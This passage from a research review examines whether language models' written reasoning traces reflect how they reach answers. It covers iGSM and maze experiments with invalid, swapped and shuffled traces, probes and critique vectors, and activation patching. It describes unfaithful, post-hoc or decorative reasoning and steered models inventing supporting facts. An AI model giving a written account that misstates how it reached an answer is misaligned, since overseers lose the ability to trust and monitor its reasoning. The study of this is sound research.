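Right answers came with invalid traces more often as the problems got longer, just as audits of large models found more flawed working on harder problems. The increase came from the model writing more invalid traces, which rose from 1% of the total to 58%. The model didn't get better at reaching right answers from them, since about a third ended correctly at every level and the last column hardly changes after 15 operations.

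Some iGSM answers are easy to get right by chance, which may help explain a figure as high as a third. A product is zero if any of its factors is zero, so 14% to 16% of the problems have the answer 0, and a program that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

At 23 operations, the share of right answers that came with invalid traces varied little across training runs, from 29% to 32% in three clean models. The first model got 58% of the answers right, the second got 47%, and the third, trained for twice as long, got 58%.

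### How the answers survived

The team sorted these invalid traces by type of error. When a step used the wrong quantity, they also sorted the trace by why the answer was still right.

| Problem with the trace | 15 operations | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program can't parse it | 1 | 54 | 352 |
| A symbol is undefined, out of order or defined twice | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
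| A quantity isn't in the problem | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong quantity, but the value is the same | 14 | 130 | 234 |
| Wrong value, later multiplied by zero | 4 | 61 | 119 |
| Wrong value feeds into the answer, which still comes out right | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong value, never used again | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Other mismatch with the problem | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 traces have a fault that shows only when the trace is compared with the problem. In one, the number of thalami in a stork should be 7 more than the number of organs in an owl. The model added 7 to the number of cells in the owl instead, but still got the right result because the owl's organ and cell counts were both 0. In another, the model used the cell count of the wrong organ, but then multiplied it by 0, so the error didn't change the result.

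In a third case, the error truly cancels out. The model miscalculated the number of animals in a national park as 15 instead of 6. The problem defines the number of zebra paddocks as 5 more than the number of animals, and the answer as 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the number of animals, so the answer is still 45, or 22 modulo 23.

These cases are the harmless and cancelling errors described in the first section. Carrying the wrong step forward by hand gives the right answer, so the network need not have repaired anything. Dziri and colleagues defined a restoration error as a wrong computation that gives a right value. Such an error would fail the arithmetic check, but no trace that the program could parse failed it.

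One trace does suggest that the model used a number it hadn't calculated in the written steps. It had to multiply the number of woodpeckers by the number of organs in each, but it had skipped the step that calculates the second number. It wrote the symbol for a different quantity, whose value was 13, and then filled in 0, the correct value for the missing one. The model may have calculated the 0 without writing the calculation down, or it may have filled in 0 because zeros are so common in these problems.

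Almost half of the 750 traces remain unexplained. The program couldn't parse 352 of them, and the team didn't classify how these still led to correct answers. In the published example of an unparsed trace, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined a lowercase u. Every quantity in that problem was 0, so the error didn't affect the answer.

### Swapped, shuffled and missing traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models of the same size on altered traces, keeping the problems and final answers correct. In the swapped version, each problem came with the trace of an unrelated problem. In the shuffled versions, they scrambled all the tokens in the first 10% to 100% of a trace's sentences into one block. They trained a final model to answer the problem directly, without a trace.

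The swapped and shuffled models never wrote a valid trace. Their accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Training traces | 1 to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
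| 100% shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Within the training range, the swapped model scored 82% and the model without a trace scored 88%, so the irrelevant trace didn't help and probably did some harm. The gap was wider at ten operations, where the swapped model solved 37% of the problems and the other solved 58%. Beyond the training range, both scored 16% to 18%, hardly better than always answering 0.

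The averages within the training range are high because more than half of the problems need five operations or fewer. The model without a trace solved every problem with up to four operations, 98% of those with five, 94% with seven, 73% with nine and 25% with fifteen. It wrote no steps and the test problems were new, so to get so many right it must have worked out the answers internally. For a network of this size, that ability starts to fail after about seven operations.

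The swapped model did much the same thing and added a useless trace. In one problem, a bass has 11 bones of one kind, a shark has the same number of another kind, and the question is how many bones the shark has. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, all equal to 0, and answered 11. In a second problem, a newt nook has 13 Gila monsters and 4 more skinks than Gila monsters, which makes 30 animals, or 7 modulo 23. The model wrote the same three lines, apart from the letters for two of the quantities, and answered 7. It could not have used those lines to determine whether the answer was 11 or 7.

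These results show what a network can learn to do internally, but the clean model was trained differently and may rely on its written steps even for short problems that another model can solve without them.

Shuffled traces were much more useful than swapped ones. On problems with 15 operations, the model with 30% of its trace sentences scrambled scored 75%, three times the score without a trace. This is strong evidence that a trace can be useful without being valid.

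Such a trace is still mostly readable, which is probably the main reason it helps. The later sentences derive the answer step by step, and the scrambled block still contains the names and values they need. In one example, the block includes the numbers 13 and 22 and the letters B and K, but doesn't show which number belongs to which letter. Two readable steps after the block correctly use B = 13 and K = 22. The hidden states at the scrambled tokens may have kept the pairs together, or the model may have worked the values out again from the problem. In another example, the model took a 5 from the block where it needed a 19, and the mistake carried through to the answer.

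With 10% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy matched the clean model's even on long problems. Two facts make this less surprising. The first step of a trace can't depend on any other, so it often copies a number from the problem, like the 18 ilea. And the validity score is all or nothing, so one scrambled sentence makes an otherwise sound derivation count as invalid. But with 75% or more scrambled, the models mostly failed to finish on problems beyond the training range, which explains why they scored lower than a program that always answers 0.

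### Irrelevant traces in mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found much larger benefits from irrelevant traces. They trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces recorded runs of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Each entry added a cell to a list of cells to explore or marked one as finished. A program replayed the entries and rejected a trace if, for example, it entered a wall, finished a cell that wasn't on the list, or led to a different path from the one in the answer.

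Models trained only on correct traces still sometimes reached the goal with an invalid trace. A model trained on mazes without loops solved 80% of new ones, and 98% of its correct paths had valid traces. A model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls solved 56% of new ones, and 81% of its correct paths had valid traces.

Longer searches widened the gap, as longer problems did in iGSM. The team trained another model on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Within that range, 88% of its correct paths had valid traces. That share fell to 62% at 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 52% at 4,000 to 4,500. The share of mazes it solved fell from 68% to 35% and then 16%.

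The team then trained a model on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the trace of a search through a different maze. On mazes without loops, this model solved 83%, compared with 80% for the model trained on correct traces and 10% for the one trained without traces. On mazes with random walls, it solved 89%, compared with 56% for the model trained on correct traces. Its traces were never valid, and reinforcement learning later raised accuracy without consistently making traces more valid.

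This seems to contradict the iGSM result, where swapped traces were worse than no traces. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer iGSM problems need more operations in sequence, while an unfamiliar type of maze only changes the layout of the same grid. This could explain why the iGSM model trained on swapped traces collapsed on long problems, but not why swapped traces were worse than no traces on problems within the training range.

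Alternatively, the maze model without traces may have learned too little. A trace from the wrong maze may still teach a model facts about the grid, such as which cells are next to each other, and a model trained only on short answers gets much less of this practice.

A test with Qwen3-8B, a larger model that already had general training, supports this explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues trained it further on 50,000 mazes without loops, with these results:

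| Training traces | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Swapped traces gave no advantage over training on answers alone, and they were clearly worse on cave-like mazes. Correct traces helped a lot on mazes with long corridors. The team considers these results largely consistent with its earlier ones, because swapped traces raised accuracy far above the 1.3% the model scored before this training. Training on answers alone is a fairer baseline than that score, since it also teaches the model the task and the answer format. The team suspects that Qwen had seen maze problems before, which would explain how well it did when trained on answers alone.

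In a separate experiment with the small models, the team swapped only some of the training traces. Accuracy was 65% with a quarter swapped, 62% with half and 60% with three quarters, but with all of them swapped it was at least as high as with correct traces. The team concludes that consistency matters more than correctness. This fits the results for partial swapping, since a model trained on a mixture can't distinguish reliable traces from unreliable ones.

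In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that text written before an answer can help a model without meaning anything to a human reader, and that calling it "thinking" creates false confidence. The scrambled iGSM traces support the first claim, at least for part of a trace. But a trace's content can matter a great deal. On iGSM problems with 20 operations, accuracy was 83% with clean traces and less than 17% with swapped ones.

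### Does the answer follow the written step?

Neither the iGSM study nor the maze study changed a written step to see whether the answer would change with it, so neither measured faithfulness. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, ran this test on even smaller models, with three layers. Their models learned to complete chains such as

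$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

where the arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The team then replaced the 18 with a random number. If it becomes 20, a model that follows the written step should answer 1, while a model that calculates from the question should still answer 96.

When the training examples contain no errors, both methods fit them perfectly, but the models learned to follow the written step. The team argues that training favours the simpler rule, and the written step needs only one operation while the question needs two. In support of this, models kept following the steps despite more errors in them when the question was harder to solve directly.

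The team introduced errors into the training examples by replacing the first number in the written step while keeping the correct final answer, so the examples in effect contained silent corrections. Models kept following their written steps when such errors were rare, but above a threshold frequency they switched to calculating the answer from the question.

One model went through both stages. Its training data had errors in 10% of the steps and 1% of the questions. Early in training, it followed the written step. Later, when the step and the question disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers, which means that it detected the conflict. By the end, it mostly ignored the step. A model can therefore learn silent correction from text in which right answers follow wrong steps.

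The clean iGSM model had no such examples in its training data. If the result carries over to a larger model and a harder task, the clean model probably followed its written steps even on short problems. This would fit the breakdown of its invalid traces with right answers. When a step used the wrong quantity, following the written steps still led to the right answer, usually because the wrong quantity had the same value as the correct one.

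In a variant of the experiment, the chains ended in a multiplication by a number c, and the team looked for signs that models skip the written step when c has special values, including 0. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the step.

### Have the models learned to reason?

Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, drew a much more favourable conclusion from it. They argue that their models learned to solve the problems through "true generalization" rather than just memorising solution templates. Even ignoring names, numbers and sentence order, problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion templates, far too many for a small model to store. Their models also solved longer problems than any in training, and Ye and colleagues counted a solution only if every step passed their checker.

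They also noticed that the models almost never calculated a quantity the question didn't need. They took this as evidence of planning, since a model has to identify the necessary quantities before it can leave out the rest. Before the model had written its first step, probes (simple classifiers trained on hidden states) could usually identify which quantities were necessary.

Puduppully and colleagues dispute the evidence from short solutions. The training traces never included unnecessary steps, so the models may have copied that style. When they trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, down from 99.9%.

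The training questions also always asked for the last quantity in the chain, which nothing else depends on, so a model could write a short solution by always working toward that quantity. To test whether the model did this, the team kept the text of the problems but asked about a randomly chosen quantity. If the manatee question asks only for salivary glands, the solution should stop after the third step. The clean model tended to continue to the total number of organs, though it almost never added the walruses.

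At 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. The old chain therefore has a modest influence on the model. But more than 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps, so the model usually adapts to the new question, which is some evidence of planning.

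The 31.6% figure is also partly due to a weaker model. Ye and colleagues reported that their model gave both a right answer and a valid trace on 77% of problems with 23 operations, while Puduppully and colleagues' model, built with the same recipe, did so on 40%. Even if the original model had answered all the remaining problems correctly but with invalid traces, at most 23% of its right answers would have had invalid traces. The true share was probably well below that.

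In a follow-up paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied mistakes in which a model starts a step before it has the values the step needs. Their models had been trained only on correct solutions, yet a probe of the hidden states recognised about 60% of these first mistakes as soon as the model named the quantity it was about to calculate. The models didn't go back to fix the mistakes, because their training text contained no corrections. Accuracy improved when the researchers used the probe to detect faulty sentences, deleted them and had the model write them again.

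## Signs of the error in hidden states

Researchers have also used probes on larger language models to test whether the hidden states indicate a mistake that the text doesn't mention, and whether they encode the right answer before it appears in the text. Either finding would make it more likely that a 66 after "12 × 8 = 86" came from the network correcting the error internally and not from a lucky guess.

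### How probes and steering vectors work

To train a probe for errors, researchers run a model on many examples and save the hidden state h at a chosen token and layer. They label each example y = 1 if it contains an error and y = 0 if it doesn't. The simplest probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

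Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The loss is large when the probe confidently gives the wrong label. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. Researchers then test the probe on new examples, usually by measuring AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen example with an error higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

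A steering vector can come from the same saved states. Researchers average the states in each group, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the result to the hidden states of a new run:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{error}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no error}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. A positive α pushes the model towards the states typical of errors, and a negative α pushes it away from them. A probe tests whether people can read information from the network, while steering tests whether shifting the hidden states along that direction changes what the model writes.

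### The right sum behind a wrong one

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums of two three-digit numbers. They saved its hidden states at the equals sign, just before the answer. They then trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit. In the last layers, the better probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. The model's first digit was wrong in half of the examples, so a probe that picked up only the digit the model was about to write would have found the correct one only about half the time.

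The probes might have done the addition themselves, since the hidden states also contain the two numbers to be added. Sun and colleagues checked this and found that probes could already read those numbers in layer 5 but could predict the sum accurately only in much deeper layers. This is decent evidence that the network computes the sum, although the deeper layers might also hold the two numbers in a form that is easier for a probe to add. The researchers conclude only that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

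Their error detectors also worked on written steps in word problems that use addition, with 80% to 90% accuracy. When the team asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it fixed up to 11% of the wrong ones without making any correct ones wrong. So a model that writes "12 × 8 = 86" may well have had some trace of the correct answer, 96, in its hidden states at the equals sign, though a later step won't necessarily use it.

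Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a clear case where the network had the right answer but didn't use it. They asked four small models to judge short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." All four could calculate every sum correctly. But they did badly when the wrong number appeared as both the sum and the final answer ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."). Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for example, got only about 12% of its test pairs right.

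The team traced the failure to the order of the layers. In the middle layers, certain attention heads (which bring in information from other tokens) compared the digits of the two written numbers. The correct sum became readable only in higher layers, after this comparison. When the team copied the hidden state from layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen's accuracy rose by around 81 points.

Writing more tokens doesn't automatically solve this problem. In an ordinary language model, each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, so a sum that first appears in layer 22 can't reach a check in layer 12 at a later token. The model would have to write the sum down first or calculate it again.

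A network may not use information that a probe can read from its hidden states, because the probe is an extra program that researchers trained with the right labels. The network may contain nothing that does the same job at the right place. The finding also fits Yee and colleagues' results with planted errors, where GPT-4 recovered much less often if the wrong value appeared twice. However, GPT-4 is far larger than these four models and may check numbers differently.

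### Signals that an answer is wrong

A network's hidden states could also indicate an error without encoding the correct value. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in six open reasoning models. They split long traces into chunks that each ended in a possible answer, had Gemini 2.0 Flash label each answer right or wrong, and trained probes on the last hidden state of each chunk. The probes' AUROC was generally above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model on AIME problems. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems worked fairly well on others, but for one model, probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.56 to 0.63 on logic puzzles.

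A tenth of the way through a chunk, a probe could already predict with about 65% accuracy whether the coming answer would be right, compared with 79% at its best. Zhang and colleagues also stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident enough, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information.

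That conclusion is a little too strong. The probe was trained on answer keys, which the model doesn't have when reasoning. A signal that looks unused may also still affect when a model stops or backtracks. And a probe can score well by detecting hard questions, because models get more of them wrong.

The same problem affects *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A probe on the hidden states at the first reasoning step predicted with an AUROC of 0.79 whether the trace would fail, compared with 0.59 for a method that used the surface text. This early signal was probably a sign of difficulty or uncertainty, since it appeared before the text contained any error for the model to recognize.

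Four interventions based on the signal also failed to fix the errors, and the paper calls the signal diagnostic, not causal. But one of the four, copying hidden states from correct traces into wrong ones, made the output incoherent and cut accuracy to zero, so that test can't show whether the model normally uses the signal.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues found that their R1 models often reached right answers after wrong thinking, and they examined the hidden states to find out why. For each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions, they paired an ordinary run with a run containing a planted error. Both runs ended in the right answer, but only the ordinary run had correct thinking. The researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer section and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of run.

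The probe's separation was almost perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on GSM8K and at least 0.996 on MATH500, which it had not been trained on. The team then subtracted the average hidden state of the ordinary runs from that of the planted-error runs and called the difference the critique vector.

A method called the logit lens shows which words the vector promotes. It multiplies the vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for possible next tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the top words included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". For the largest R1 model, they included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase for "but actually".

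These words are probably the best evidence in the paper that the network registers a conflict. In the runs that produced the vector, the models usually recalculated without comment, yet their hidden states shifted towards words of disagreement. Qwen's list also includes "really" and a fragment of a word, which don't clearly express disagreement. Both lists come from later layers than the team used for steering (layer 29 compared with 21 for Qwen3-4B, and 57 compared with 44 for the largest R1 model), so the vectors that promote these words are not quite the ones that changed the models' behaviour.

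### Error detection or a different context?

The near-perfect separation is much weaker evidence. Only one group of runs has a wrong calculation in the context, and the model draws on that context at every answer token. A probe could separate the groups using any consistent difference, such as GPT-5's style in the planted openings or a mismatch between the number in the thinking and the number in the answer. On GSM8K, the separation was high almost from the first layers, where a network has done little processing. This suggests that fairly superficial differences are enough to separate the groups.

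Phan and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran two further tests to answer it. In the first, they applied the original probe to runs where the planted error had led to a wrong final answer. If the probe detects only corrupted thinking, it should class these runs as recovered too. The table gives the percentage of runs that it classed as recovered.

| Model | Recovered runs | Unrecovered runs | Unrecovered runs, question hidden |
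|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.5% | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| R1, 8 billion parameters | 99.8% | 67.4% | 66.0% |
| R1, 14 billion | 98.7% | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| R1, 32 billion | 99.8% | 67.8% | 33.7% |

The team compares the scores of unrecovered runs with the 50% that a random classifier would give and concludes that the probe doesn't merely detect corrupted reasoning. The right comparison is with ordinary runs, which should score close to 0% because the probe almost never confused them with recovered runs. Unrecovered runs scored 64% to 68%, so the probe responds largely to the corrupted context. Recovered runs scored higher still, so it also responds to something that differs between recovered and unrecovered runs.

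In the second test, the team trained a new probe to separate recovered from unrecovered runs. AUROC was 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH500. All the runs contained planted errors, which removes the difference in context, but the hidden states still come from the answer section. In a recovered run, that section contains a correct calculation that contradicts the thinking, while in an unrecovered run it contains a wrong answer. The probe may therefore detect a repair that is already visible in the text. Recovered runs probably also involve easier questions on average.

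A probe's position matters because hidden states taken after a piece of reasoning may contain information copied from the written text, a general point made in *Why2Speak* (2026). For a fairer test, the team could save the hidden state at the end of the thinking section, before the first word of the answer, and use it to predict whether the model will recover. Comparing different runs on the same question would keep difficulty constant.

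*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested more directly whether detecting an error leads to recovery. In five models, a linear probe detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but its score didn't predict whether an error reached the final answer. With a written trace, the probe worked as well as before, while accuracy on the corrupted problems fell to 1.2%. So a network can carry a clear sign of an error and still almost always answer wrong. Phan and colleagues' case for internal correction would be quite weak if they had found only a readable signal.

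### What steering adds

Phan and colleagues also tested for a causal effect by adding the critique vector to the hidden states while the models worked on problems with planted errors. Without steering, Qwen3-4B got 77% of the GSM8K answers right. Adding the vector raised its accuracy to nearly 90%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to slightly above 50%. Steering also made all four models somewhat better at finding errors in other solutions. As a control, the team steered with the model's input vector for the word "wrong", which had no consistent effect.

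The gains on ordinary benchmarks, without planted errors, were modest. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adding the vector.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 → 56.7 | 46.7 → 53.3 | 57.7 → 62.9 | 93.0 → 92.8 |
| R1, 8 billion parameters | 50.0 → 50.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 70.7 → 70.7 | 89.9 → 89.9 |
| R1, 14 billion | 56.7 → 60.0 | 46.7 → 46.7 | 71.3 → 70.3 | 94.2 → 95.6 |
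| R1, 32 billion | 63.3 → 66.7 | 53.3 → 53.3 | 89.2 → 89.6 | 94.3 → 95.0 |

Accuracy rose in only seven of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in seven and fell in two, although the team describes the gains as consistent. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a rise of 3.3 points is one more correct answer. The largest GSM8K gain was for Qwen3-4B, whose starting score of 57.7% is puzzling because it is lower than the 77% the model got with planted errors and far below the 96% in the team's unedited runs. Unfinished answers or formatting problems may have lowered the starting score, and steering could have changed those too.

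The planted-error results are much stronger and show that later layers respond to the vector, but they don't show that the models use it to correct errors silently. In one of the team's examples, the largest R1 model checked and accepted a solution containing 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. With the vector added, it wrote "Wait, hold on!" and worked out that the sum is 29, making the correction in its written output. A vector that promotes "Wait" and "Nope" may raise accuracy simply because the model writes more checks, much as adding the word "Wait" to the text does.

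Subtracting the vector comes closer to testing whether recovery depends on it. Recovery fell but didn't disappear, so either the models have other ways to recover or the subtraction only partly removed the signal. Subtracting it throughout the run may also have suppressed ordinary written checks. To isolate silent correction, researchers could subtract the vector only during the answer section and see whether the model starts copying the wrong result.

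In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single number puzzle and found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its answers. The network therefore used these heads for verification, rather than just containing information that a probe could read. However, a model trained on one puzzle may be much simpler internally than a general-purpose model.

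### When the answer becomes readable

A model could also ignore a written mistake because it had the answer from the start. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They took hidden states at the last token before the explanation began, and subtracted the average for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers. They could then predict the model's final answer from how closely a new hidden state aligned with this difference, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written steps helped most.

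Adding or subtracting the same vector while the models wrote often flipped their answers, and more often than random vectors of equal size did. In some cases, the model invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These latter cases closely resemble illogical shortcuts and show that steering a model towards an answer can produce one. But the team steered the tokens of the final answer as well as those of the explanation, so the vector may have changed the answer directly. Steering had little success in a reasoning model.

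The written explanation can still override an answer the model reached early. On questions about anachronisms, Cox and colleagues could predict a model's final answer almost perfectly before it wrote its explanation. When they replaced the explanation with a misleading one, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning traces of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so the team used attention probes, which learn to combine hidden states from many tokens. They also cut traces short and asked for an immediate answer, and had another model judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the final answer could be read early on, well before the text revealed it.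 On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Word problems seem to behave more like GPQA than MMLU. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered GSM8K questions after each step of their own traces. The right answer was rarely available early and emerged step by step. If these models silently corrected a mistake in the middle of such a problem, they would usually have to recalculate something, because they had no correct answer from the start to return to.

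A probe that finds an answer in the middle of a trace may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles with several candidate answers and saved the hidden state just before a model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another probe, trained on the same states to find the eventual answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In the apples problem, a probe that could read 96 from the hidden state just before the model writes "96" would not be evidence of a hidden repair.

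Next-word prediction doesn't explain every early answer. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read from its hidden states than the next candidate. Boppana and colleagues found early answers in a similar setting, so their MMLU result probably doesn't come only from predicting the next word. However, the models, tasks and probes all changed between the two experiments, and the team couldn't determine which change mattered.

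### Solutions hidden in failed traces

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems step by step and saved the hidden states. They then asked the same questions again, this time for only the answer, and replaced one hidden state at the end of the prompt with one saved from the step-by-step solution. For more than 99% of the questions, at least one such replacement led to the right answer, including nearly all the questions where the step-by-step solution had failed.

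That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the team tried every token of the trace in about half of the layers. For Llama, with about 179 tokens per trace, that is almost 3,000 attempts per question. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning solves 85% of these problems, and thousands of fresh attempts would probably also solve most of the rest at least once.

The outputs after a replacement also suggest that the hidden states seldom contained a finished answer. When Llama gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely above the 8.7% it got without a replacement. When the replacement caused it to write out full reasoning, despite the instruction not to, it was right 62.5% of the time. In many cases, the copied state seems to have made the model solve the problem again in writing.

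States from the beginning of the trace worked best. When the model was allowed a long enough output, a state from a single position and layer in the first quarter led to right answers for 80% of the questions, close to the rate for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Random vectors of the same size reproduced only 20.7% of the successes, so the early states do contain something useful. But that may be little more than the question and a tendency to work in steps, so the result doesn't show that a solution survived the later mistake.

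Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks in a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). For each question, they averaged the states that had led to the right answer, subtracted half the average of those that hadn't, and turned the model's last hidden state before the answer toward the resulting direction. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for step-by-step reasoning, and Llama needed only about 19 tokens per question.

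However, the researchers used the correct answer to choose which states to average. On a yes-or-no question, the resulting direction may simply push the model towards "yes" when "yes" is correct. An average of the directions across a whole task, which could not contain the answer to any particular question, left Llama's accuracy at 46%.

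## Interventions on activations and limits on unwritten computation

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, which a probe alone can't show. Researchers run the model on two versions of a problem, copy some hidden states from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. They can choose which states to copy, so they can test a single written step.

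### Swapping one step in a chain of lookups

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested chains of lookups among made-up names, which the model can't have memorised. Suppose the prompt contains these facts:

- The guide of Tovar is Grunkum.
- The rival of Grunkum is Plim.
- The rival of Wessel is Dorp.

The model has to name the rival of Tovar's guide. It writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and "Step 2: Plim", then answers Plim. In a second version of the prompt, Tovar's guide is Wessel, so the model writes Wessel, then Dorp.

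The researchers replace the hidden states at "Grunkum" in the first run with those saved at "Wessel" in the second. The text of the first run still reads "Grunkum", and its prompt still names Grunkum as the guide. If the model then continues to Dorp, it must have used the hidden states at the written step.

A step counts as load-bearing only if the swap leads to the predicted answer, here Dorp. This criterion is strict because a swap that merely disrupted the network could produce any name. The chains had two to six lookups, or hops, with 50 problems of each length. The team used only runs in which the model had followed the required format and answered correctly.

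| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs out of 250 | 224 | 120 |
| Swap gives the predicted answer | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Text edit gives the predicted answer | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Gap on matched cases | 11.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Swap, 2 hops | 75% to 79% at every length | 68.4% |
| Swap, 6 hops | 75% to 79% at every length | 29.7% |
| Effect vanishes by | Layer 20 of 36 | Layers 12 to 16 of 28 |

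The controls for Qwen3-4B make the result fairly convincing. Putting the same hidden states at a random position gave the predicted answer 9% to 13% of the time, and swapping them after the model had answered never did. Inserting states for a name from an unrelated problem produced that name 1% to 15% of the time. The team also swapped the fact in the prompt and had the model rewrite the whole trace, which gave the predicted answer 83% of the time. The paper treats this as the most a swap could achieve and says that the written steps reach about 96% of it, although 76.9 is 93% of 83.

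For the smaller model, the steps mattered less as the chains got longer, even though longer chains should be harder to solve without written steps. The team concludes that the weaker model's steps become decorative on harder problems. But a swap can also fail because the model makes a mistake in a later lookup, and a weak model has more chances to do so in a long chain. The same mistakes should affect the text edits, which still worked 9 to 19 points more often, so these mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

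### Why text edits move the answer more often

For the text edits, the researchers replaced "Grunkum" with "Wessel" in the trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Qwen3-4B, the text edit gave the predicted answer and the swap didn't in 111 matched cases, while the reverse happened in 14. The researchers conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps.

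Part of the gap probably comes from how patching works. A text edit changes the word at every layer. A swap at layer 8 changes what later tokens can read from layer 9 upwards, but their lower layers still read the original Grunkum, so the network receives both names. By layer 20, later tokens could already have read the original name at many lower layers. The vanishing effect therefore shows roughly where later tokens read the step, not that the step has no influence.

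Patching is also imperfect. A name can take up to three tokens, and if the two names differ in length, the swap covers only part of one of them. The text edits worked more often than the supposed ceiling of 83%, which suggests that some swaps failed for technical reasons.

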